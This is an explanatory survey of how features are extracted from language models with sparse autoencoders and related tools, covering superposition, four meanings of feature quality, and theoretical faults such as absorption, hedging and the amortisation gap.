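# The quality of features extracted from language models

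## What feature extraction is, and four meanings of quality

Feature extraction is a family of methods for splitting a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can name. One part might be active on Arabic text, another on legal language, and another on flattery. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings rather than from its outputs alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this work is needed because people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. What it learns is stored in a very large collection of unlabelled numbers.

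A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the model itself represents. Extraction methods produce *latents*, the units of a learned dictionary. Researchers often call both "features", which is convenient but hides the main question about quality, which is whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer of the model updates that vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector that accumulates these results is called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that interpretability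 researchers often use, the residual stream has 512 numbers.

Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP projects the residual stream into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back down. Each coordinate of the larger space is called a neuron.

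Neurons seem a natural unit to study because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This makes their axes special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not, since rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it gives essentially the same model. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but neurons in language models are often harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, and a unit with a single meaning is called *monosemantic*. In 2023, examples like this one persuaded many people to look for a different unit, though some researchers now dispute that neurons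 need to be decomposed at all.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the model stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A case with two dimensions and three features shows how that can work. Point the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

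An activation stores features as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, where −0.5 is the cosine of 120 degrees. Features 2 and 3 are absent, so their nonzero readings are interference. The function ReLU acts as a threshold that removes this interference by turning negative numbers into zero and leaving positive numbers unchanged. After ReLU, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which exactly match the features' strengths.

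The scheme fails when features are active together. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features are read at half their true strength. With all three at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is $(0,0)$, the same as when no feature is active. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

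The same picture shows why single coordinates mislead. The second coordinate is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, and the first coordinate changes with all three features. Someone who studied the coordinates one at a time would find both polysemantic, even though each underlying feature has a single meaning.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active often, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, with overlaps. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features this way. For three equally important, equally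 sparse features in two dimensions, the triangle above is the best solution. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features.

These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Their example has a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires in both A and B, the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. This reasoning, along with failed experiments,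 led Bricken and colleagues to give up on training models whose neurons each have one meaning and to decompose already trained models instead.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, we may be able to recover the list. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately, with little compute. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active latents. It works in four steps.

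1. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$. The result has $m$ entries, one per latent, and $m$ is usually much larger than $d$.
2. The vector $z$ is the sparse code. Most of its entries are zero. The average number of latents active on a token is called L0.
3. The decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ belongs to one latent and is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds when it is active.
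4. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much sparsity is worth.

An SAE is trained without labels for what its latents should mean. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that without the sparsity penalty, the network could copy its input through the wide middle layer to the output. The penalty prevents this, and researchers hope that the solution with the lowest training loss is then a dictionary of the model's own features.

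Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because it is weaker. A stronger method might recover features that the language model itself has no way to read from its activations. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary MLP layer, so the model could plausibly read the features it finds.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks latent values even when the SAE has the correct directions and activates the correct latent. In the triangle example, suppose that an SAE has already found the three correct directions and receives the activation $(1,0)$. Only latent 1 should be active, with some value $c$. The loss is then $(1-c)^2+\lambda c$, which is smallest at $c=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the latent's value is 0.9, although the true strength is 1.

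Most later designs change the rule for which latents may be active:

- *TopK* SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to language models, keep the $k$ largest latents and set the rest to zero. There is no L1 penalty, so the shrinkage goes away and the researcher chooses L0 directly.
- *BatchTopK* SAEs spread the budget over a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, report better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.
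- *JumpReLU* SAEs learn a threshold for activation. Values below it become zero, and values above it pass through unshrunk.
- *Matryoshka* SAEs nest several dictionaries inside one another. A small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without help, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

All of these designs are meant to give good reconstruction at low L0. However, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. Such an SAE would be a lookup table with an entry for every activation, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

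### Transcoders, probes and difference-in-means vectors

A *transcoder* has the same shape as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a component's output from its input. The component is usually an MLP. The transcoder's latents are therefore candidate pieces of the component's computation. In Grindrod's toy example, if an MLP deals mainly with the forms of words, a transcoder's latents will mostly concern those forms, while an SAE at the same place has to account for everything in the activation, whether or not the MLP uses it. In practice the two methods find many of the same features.

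The other two tools start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on activations with labelled examples, such as positive and negative reviews. A *difference-in-means vector* is even simpler. It is the average activation over examples that have a property minus the average over examples that lack it. Probes, difference-in-means vectors and latents each give a direction, and *steering* means adding such a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Probes and difference-in-means vectors take little compute, but they need labels and can only find what someone thought to look for. An SAE needs no labels, but it returns thousands or millions of latents that someone then has to interpret.

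### Where the methods came from

The idea of naming what a network has learned comes largely from work on images. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns further in. Other researchers explained a classifier's decisions using concepts that people had chosen in advance, such as stripes, by looking for a direction in the activations for each concept. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed treating whole networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms, which they called circuits. The mathematics of the SAE is older and goes back to sparse coding in the 1990s.

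After the toy models of 2022, two groups published SAE results on language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from sample texts, and a language model then used only that description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. Each latent's score measured how well the predictions matched its actual activity. On average, the latents scored higher than random directions, the raw coordinates and two standard statistical decompositions, but the difference shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the final one. Scores also varied a good deal between latents, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary.

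Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from their one-layer model. One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The Arabic latent is about as good as a single latent gets, and Bricken and colleagues said they had picked the latents they presented in detail because they were easy to check.

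In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on large models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 respectively. Anthropic's largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, meaning that they activated at least once in 10 million tokens. OpenAI's had 16 million, of which 7% were dead. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a Claude latent for "sycophantic praise" and a GPT-4 latent for the thought that humans have flaws. The best-known latent from that year represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers forced it to a high value, Claude kept talking about the bridge and said that it was the bridge. Grindrod calls this kind of steering somewhat artificial, because a visible effect requires a higher activation than the latent would normally reach.

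### Four meanings of quality

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE was working, but did not find a satisfactory one. Instead, they combined several methods: reading examples by hand, checking how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error, and using toy models with known answers. Part of the difficulty is that "working" can mean several things. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and distinguished four meanings: recoverability, semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility. These can agree, but their definitions do not guarantee it.

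Imagine a latent that tends to be active on favourable film reviews, and that somebody has labelled "positive sentiment". How good is it?

**Recoverability** is whether a method finds the features that someone knows or has specified to be there. With artificial data, researchers can compare the method's features directly with the true directions, because they chose those directions themselves. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, so researchers write down some features they would expect a good dictionary to contain. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and gave sentiment as an example of a feature that should turn up. For each task, they fitted a tiny classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result. The imaginary latent would probably do well. But the test, as they concede, depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.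 If the model represents "this critic approves" and "this customer is satisfied" as separate features, one broad sentiment latent could score well without matching either of them.

**Semantic interpretability** is whether a description of the latent predicts when it is active or what it does. Almost any label fits the examples that suggested it, so a fair test uses new texts, including some on which a wrong description would make wrong predictions. For example, if the latent is active on "Everyone promised me a brilliant, moving film, and this is not it," then it tracks words of praise, and "positive sentiment" is the wrong description. The same latent could still have passed the recoverability test, since words of praise are good evidence of a good opinion in ordinary reviews. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an over-broad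 explanation that covered every "stop" got a high automatic score.

**Mechanistic faithfulness** is whether the latent corresponds to something that the unmodified model computes with. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between a feature that predicts sentiment, one that can be used to steer sentiment, and one that carries the model's own judgement of sentiment. Each claim needs its own test. They give an example with three-number activations in which steering succeeds even though the third claim is false. Applied to sentiment, a positive text produces the activation $(2,0,1)$ and a negative text produces $(0,0,0)$. The rest of the model adds the second and third numbers and ignores the first, so its output is 1 for the positive text and 0 for the negative one, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. A latent whose direction points equally along the first two numbers detects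 sentiment correctly because the first number differs between the texts. Copying the latent's component from the positive text into the negative one changes the negative activation to $(1,1,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, as it would if the latent carried the model's judgement. But the intervention acts through the second number, which the model does not use to distinguish the texts on its own, and leaves the third unchanged.

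This constructed example illustrates an argument by Makelov and colleagues. It shows that a latent can detect sentiment and control the output without being part of the mechanism, but not that trained SAEs commonly behave this way. The opposite error is also possible. If a model computes sentiment along two parallel routes, deleting a latent that it uses may not change the output.

**Behavioural utility** is whether the latent helps with a stated task, compared with the alternatives. The latent in the three-number example fails on faithfulness but might still be a good sentiment detector or useful for steering the model. Utility also depends on details that have little to do with the dictionary, such as the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment in which an intervention on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised the F1 score (a measure of classification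 accuracy) on a standard sentiment test by 37.19 points with one prompt and by 2.96 with another.

The goal matters just as much. Features that represent which language a text is in help make a chatbot answer in a chosen language, but they interfere with a search system that should match questions and documents across languages, and one such system deletes them. So readers learn little from a report that an SAE is "useful" unless it includes the task and the competing method.

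### Why quality is a bottleneck

Feature extraction is rarely the last step of a project. Bricken and colleagues saw identifying the right components as the first step in understanding a network, and the later steps build on the extracted units without re-examining them.

Circuit tracing is the clearest case of an explanation that depends on accurate labels. Anthropic researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to several later layers, and drew graphs with arrows showing how labeled latents influence one another and the output. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph runs from latents for capitals and states through one for Texas to the answer "Austin". If the "Texas" latent is actually active on anything to do with the American South, the explanation may be wrong even if all the arrows are numerically correct.

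For monitoring, mechanistic faithfulness matters less than whether a latent is active every time its concept is present, because the monitor raises an alarm when the latent becomes active. In a known fault called absorption, a specialised latent activates instead of a general one on some of the cases that belong to the general one. The general latent stays at zero on those cases, so its inactivity is no evidence that the information is absent.

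In an audit, researchers search a model for traits its developers did not intend, often by reading descriptions of latents. Nobody can check millions of descriptions by hand, so the auditor has to trust both the dictionary and the automatic labels. If a search finds nothing, the trait may be absent, a misleading label may have hidden it, or the dictionary may have no latent for it.

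## Theory: when a sparse dictionary can recover a model's features

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the simplest account of language models, every activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. Even if this is true, an SAE might not recover the model's own directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four places where recovery can fail: the geometry of the features, the rule for how many latents may be active, the training data, and the encoder. Mathematicians have proved that recovery works under certain conditions, but language models probably don't meet all of them.

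### What the theorems require

Under the hypothesis, an activation is $x=Az$, where the columns of $A$ are $M$ feature directions of length 1 and $z$ lists their strengths. Since there are more directions than dimensions, many different lists of strengths give the same activation. In the triangle of three directions 120 degrees apart, for example, the strengths $(1,1,0)$ and $(2,2,1)$ give the same activation because the directions sum to zero. To determine $z$ uniquely, we have to assume that few features are active and that their directions do not overlap too much.

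The usual measure of overlap is *coherence*, $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If at most $k$ features are active at once, $\mu<1/(2k-1)$ guarantees that only one sparse code fits each activation. The triangle has $\mu=0.5$, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two.

This condition is restrictive at the scale of a language model. The Welch bound implies that $M$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have a coherence of at least $\sqrt{(M-d)/(d(M-1))}$. For 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.0154, so the guarantee can cover at most 33 active features, however the directions are arranged.

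A less strict condition, the *restricted isometry property*, concerns combinations of directions instead of the worst pair. In one version, $\|Av\|\ge\gamma\|v\|$ must hold, for some fixed $\gamma>0$, for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Two codes with $k$ active features each can differ in up to $2k$ entries, so this condition ensures that no two such codes give the same activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) notes that many kinds of random directions have this property once $d$ exceeds roughly a constant times $k\log(M/k)$. For a million features with 100 active, $k\ln(M/k)$ is about 920, so several thousand dimensions might be enough. But learned directions need not behave like random ones, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries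 satisfy either kind of condition.

Overlap also does less harm than coherence suggests if the overlapping features rarely occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interference between two latents as the product of three numbers: the cosine between their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their values when they are. Two latents that are never active together therefore have zero interference, however similar their directions.

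The results so far assume the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it from examples, which adds conditions on the data. The recovery theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires that each example has a limited number of features, that each feature is strong enough on average when it is present, and that there are at least as many examples as features. Other theorems make the much stronger assumption that every set of $k$ features occurs together in many different proportions. With only 1,000 features and five active at a time, there are about eight trillion such sets. Some sets are also impossible, such as those that include a feature for the word "short" but not the feature for starting with S.

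*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the extreme case where an activation almost never contains more than one feature. Classical theorems allow more features per activation but, as Costa and Tolooshams point out, they typically assume that features switch on independently. Many features in language don't, and most of the known faults of SAEs result from this dependence.

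### Absorption

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "the word *short*". They are perpendicular and have length 1. Most words that start with S have the activation $p$, and "short" has $p+c$.

The dictionary $\{p,c\}$ contains exactly the model's features. It rebuilds "short" with two active latents, each with value 1, so the L1 cost is 2. Now replace $c$ with $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, which also has length 1. This latent rebuilds "short" without help if its value is $\sqrt2$:

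$$\sqrt2\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt2}=p+c$$

The reconstruction error is still zero, but the sparsity penalty has fallen from 2 to about 1.41. Nothing changes for the other S words. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the $p$ latent does not activate on "short". An encoder can easily produce this behaviour because the direction $p-c$ has a dot product of 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p+c$.

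*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this fault absorption and proved that it lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. There is also no loss barrier between the correct dictionary and the absorbed one. If the second latent contains a share $\delta$ of $p$, the L1 penalty on "short" is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}+1-\delta$, which falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt2$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption by itself. A TopK SAE that allows one active latent can rebuild "short" exactly only with the absorbed dictionary. A lemma in *C²R* (2026) covers both L1 and TopK SAEs.

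In a toy test, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 absorbed the direction of feature 0, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. Varying the strength of feature 0 made the absorption partial. With both features at strength 1, the latent for feature 0 had a value of 0.22 instead of 1, and when feature 0 fell to 0.75, its latent did not activate.

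They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Identifying a word's first letter is a good test because the correct answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations of single words and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to be rarely wrong when active but to miss many words, while those in high-L0 SAEs tended to miss fewer words but to be wrong more often when active.

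Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a "starts with S" latent. It was active on most S words, but not on "short". On that word, latent 1085 was active instead, and it responded to variants such as "short" and "SHORT". Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the researchers removed the S component from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the first letter from latent 1085 while latent 6510 was inactive.

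Absorption occurred in every one of the hundreds of SAEs tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The measured rates depend on thresholds chosen by inspecting examples. They probably understate the problem, since the metric ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active. The metric also can't be used after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

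### Splitting and composition

In *splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". This does little harm, because the two latents together cover the whole concept and a researcher can find both. Absorption is the harmful form of splitting, because the general latent remains but has exceptions that its label does not mention.

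Narrower latents can also appear when the features are unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would match the model's features, but a larger SAE could instead have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each coloured shape would then need one active latent rather than two, and if colour and shape are equally strong, the L1 penalty again falls from 2 to $\sqrt2$. We would learn less from the larger dictionary because it doesn't show that colour and shape are separate.

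That trick works only when the strengths of colour and shape have a fixed ratio. A single "blue square" direction cannot reconstruct an input that is strongly blue but weakly square. Similarly, an absorbed direction cannot reconstruct "starts with S" and "short" when their strengths vary separately. This matters a great deal in the debate over whether larger SAEs fix the problem.

### Too few latents, or too few active

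When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has fewer latents than there are features, the latent direction that gives the best reconstruction may match none of them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied an SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features. In one example, the parent feature occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with its child in 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, the average squared error is 0.10, all from the missing child. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is turned about 17 degrees toward the child.

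In *hedging*, the latent for one feature picks up part of another feature that is correlated with it. Any correlation can cause this, and a negative one makes the latent pick up a negative amount of the other feature. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. It gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been free of hedging, adding new ones should not have changed their directions. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Every SAE showed some hedging, and it was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge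 more, because their small first group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE.

Setting L0 too low has a similar effect even when there are enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. One with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent, and one with an L0 of 18 learned many latents correctly and others incorrectly. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

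The paper gives the example that, in a language model, this could make a latent for French poetry contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two topics rarely occur together.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average absolute cosine between decoder directions should be lowest near the right L0. This held in the toy model, and on Gemma-2-2B the L0 chosen this way matched the one that performed best on classification tasks that use a few latents. From this they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The toy result is solid, but applying the method to real models assumes that their features are roughly perpendicular lines. Starting with a high L0 is also safer, because SAEs that started too high and were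 lowered to 11 learned the right features, while those that started too low did not fully recover.

### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

Even with the correct dictionary, the encoder has to infer which latents should be active. An SAE does this in one step, while classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation separately. The accuracy lost by encoding in one step is called the *amortisation gap*.

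The triangle shows why the gap can be unavoidable. Allow up to two features to be active, each at strength 1, and ask for an encoder that reports feature 1 correctly. Its output before the threshold is $u\cdot x+b$, and this must equal 1 in three cases:

- Feature 1 is active alone, and $x=(1,0)$.
- Features 1 and 2 are active, and $x=(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$.
- Features 1 and 3 are active, and $x=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$.

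The last two activations add up to the first. Adding their equations gives $u\cdot(1,0)+2b=2$, while the first case gives $u\cdot(1,0)+b=1$, so $b=1$ and $u=0$. The encoder therefore gives feature 1 a strength of 1 on every input, including those where it is absent. But a search that tries every pair of directions with non-negative strengths always finds the right answer.

O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that an encoder of this form must make errors on some inputs whenever two or more features can be active and there are more features than dimensions. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a search would find the true codes. In their synthetic tests, encoders with an extra hidden layer predicted the true codes better. On GPT-2, more expressive encoders also gave more interpretable latents.

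The theorem covers all possible sparse inputs, but a model may produce only a small fraction of them. Costa and Tolooshams note that the gap can be small on data like the training data. A better search also doesn't necessarily find codes closer to what the model uses, which was one reason Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak encoder. Closing the gap gives the best sparse code for a given dictionary, which is useful only if the dictionary is right.

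### Features that are not lines

Language models represent some concepts along curves rather than straight lines. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shapes for colours, temperatures and years in Llama-3.1-8B. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. Gradually moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers.

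Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point exactly, with an average L1 penalty of $4/\pi\approx1.27$. Because a circle has no preferred directions, turning all four by the same angle gives a different dictionary with the same penalty and zero error, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. Eight evenly spaced latents lower the penalty to about 1.05, which encourages splitting the circle into more pieces, but the position of the splits is still arbitrary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the same incentive to split when a feature fills a sphere in a larger subspace.

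This could explain some of the disagreement between SAEs that differ only in their seed. Two runs may have divided the same circle at different points, and both may describe it correctly.

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE *captures* a curved shape if a fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs all of it. They prove that an ideal encoder achieves this if the dictionary contains such a group, has low enough coherence and gives a low reconstruction error. Otherwise the shape may *shatter* into pieces, each with its own latents, or be *diluted* across many overlapping latents that each cover part of it. In synthetic data with four shapes active at a time, capture was best with about four active latents and worse with fewer or more.

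None of the five kinds of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B represented any of the shapes with a compact group of latents. Reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions each shape needed, which is consistent with dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone looking at any one of these latents would not guess that the model represents years on a smooth timeline. Steering with one of them could also push the activation off the curve, into a region where the model's own activations do not normally fall.

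### Are latents the basic units?

If SAEs recovered the model's features, larger SAEs should eventually give a definitive list of features. Leask and colleagues call units *canonical* if they are unique, complete, and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

To test for completeness, they used *stitching*, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a latent should improve the reconstruction if it brings new information, and worsen it if it duplicates what the small SAE already has, because that information is then counted twice. Some latents improved the reconstruction and others worsened it. Those whose cosine similarity with every latent in the small SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one for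 the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs therefore miss some features altogether, as expected, but this does not show that large SAEs do too.

The test of atomicity is more troubling, because it suggests that latents can be split into smaller parts. It used a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, trained on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs with about as many latents as the meta-SAE.

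However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The result could mean that there are no basic units, and that every dictionary size gives a different but equally good description. It could also mean that the units exist and the SAE has merged several of them, as "short" was merged with "starts with S". Leask and colleagues doubt that simply training larger SAEs will help, though their experiments did not include very large ones. They advise choosing the size that suits the task.

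### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the second reading in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and a model with $M$ features, which they call *atoms*, at most $K$ of which are active at once. Their first theorem assumes the restricted isometry property and data in which every set of $K$ atoms occurs in enough different proportions. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. The only exact dictionary with $M$ latents and at most $K$ active at once is the one made up of the atoms.

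They explain this with an analogy to vocabulary. If you saw a tree beside a sidewalk every day, you might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree alone, you would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so you would be better off with the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk".

Real SAEs have fewer latents than there are atoms and only approximate the activations. The second theorem, the *recovery principle*, deals with this. Let $p_i$ be how often atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the total frequency of all the atoms after the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a near-optimal error recovers every atom for which

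$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so larger SAEs recover more and more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with $\sqrt m$, which for 131,072 latents is 362 times an unknown constant. In simulations the SAEs recovered many more.

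A third theorem extends the principle to parents and children, which seems to contradict the proof that absorption lowers the loss. The difference is in the assumptions. For a parent with direction $a_i$ and strength $z_i$, and a child with direction $a_j$ and strength $z_j$, the same activation can be written in many ways:

$$z_ia_i+z_ja_j=(z_i+\lambda z_j)\,a_i+z_j\,(a_j-\lambda a_i)$$

Absorption is the case $\lambda=-1$. The parent's latent then has the value $z_i-z_j$, which is zero if both strengths are 1, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues. Peng and colleagues let the child be stronger than the parent, which would make this value negative. An SAE does not allow negative values, so $\lambda$ cannot be negative and the parent's latent stays active whenever the parent is present. Their theorem also fixes the number of active latents and, unlike an L1 penalty, does not favor smaller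 values. Whether absorption is the best solution therefore depends on how strengths vary inside real models and on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

The theory makes three predictions that people can check without knowing the atoms:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share latents for the features that are common in both.
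3. Large enough SAEs should have latents for both parents and children, even where a medium-sized SAE has lost the parent.

Peng and colleagues tested them with TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for uses such as search, whereas most SAE research studies token-by-token activations.

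For the first prediction, two latents counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 73% of the latents in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, as did 69% for Nemotron. Matching latents by when they were active gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. If larger SAEs only split concepts into finer ones, these percentages should have been much lower.

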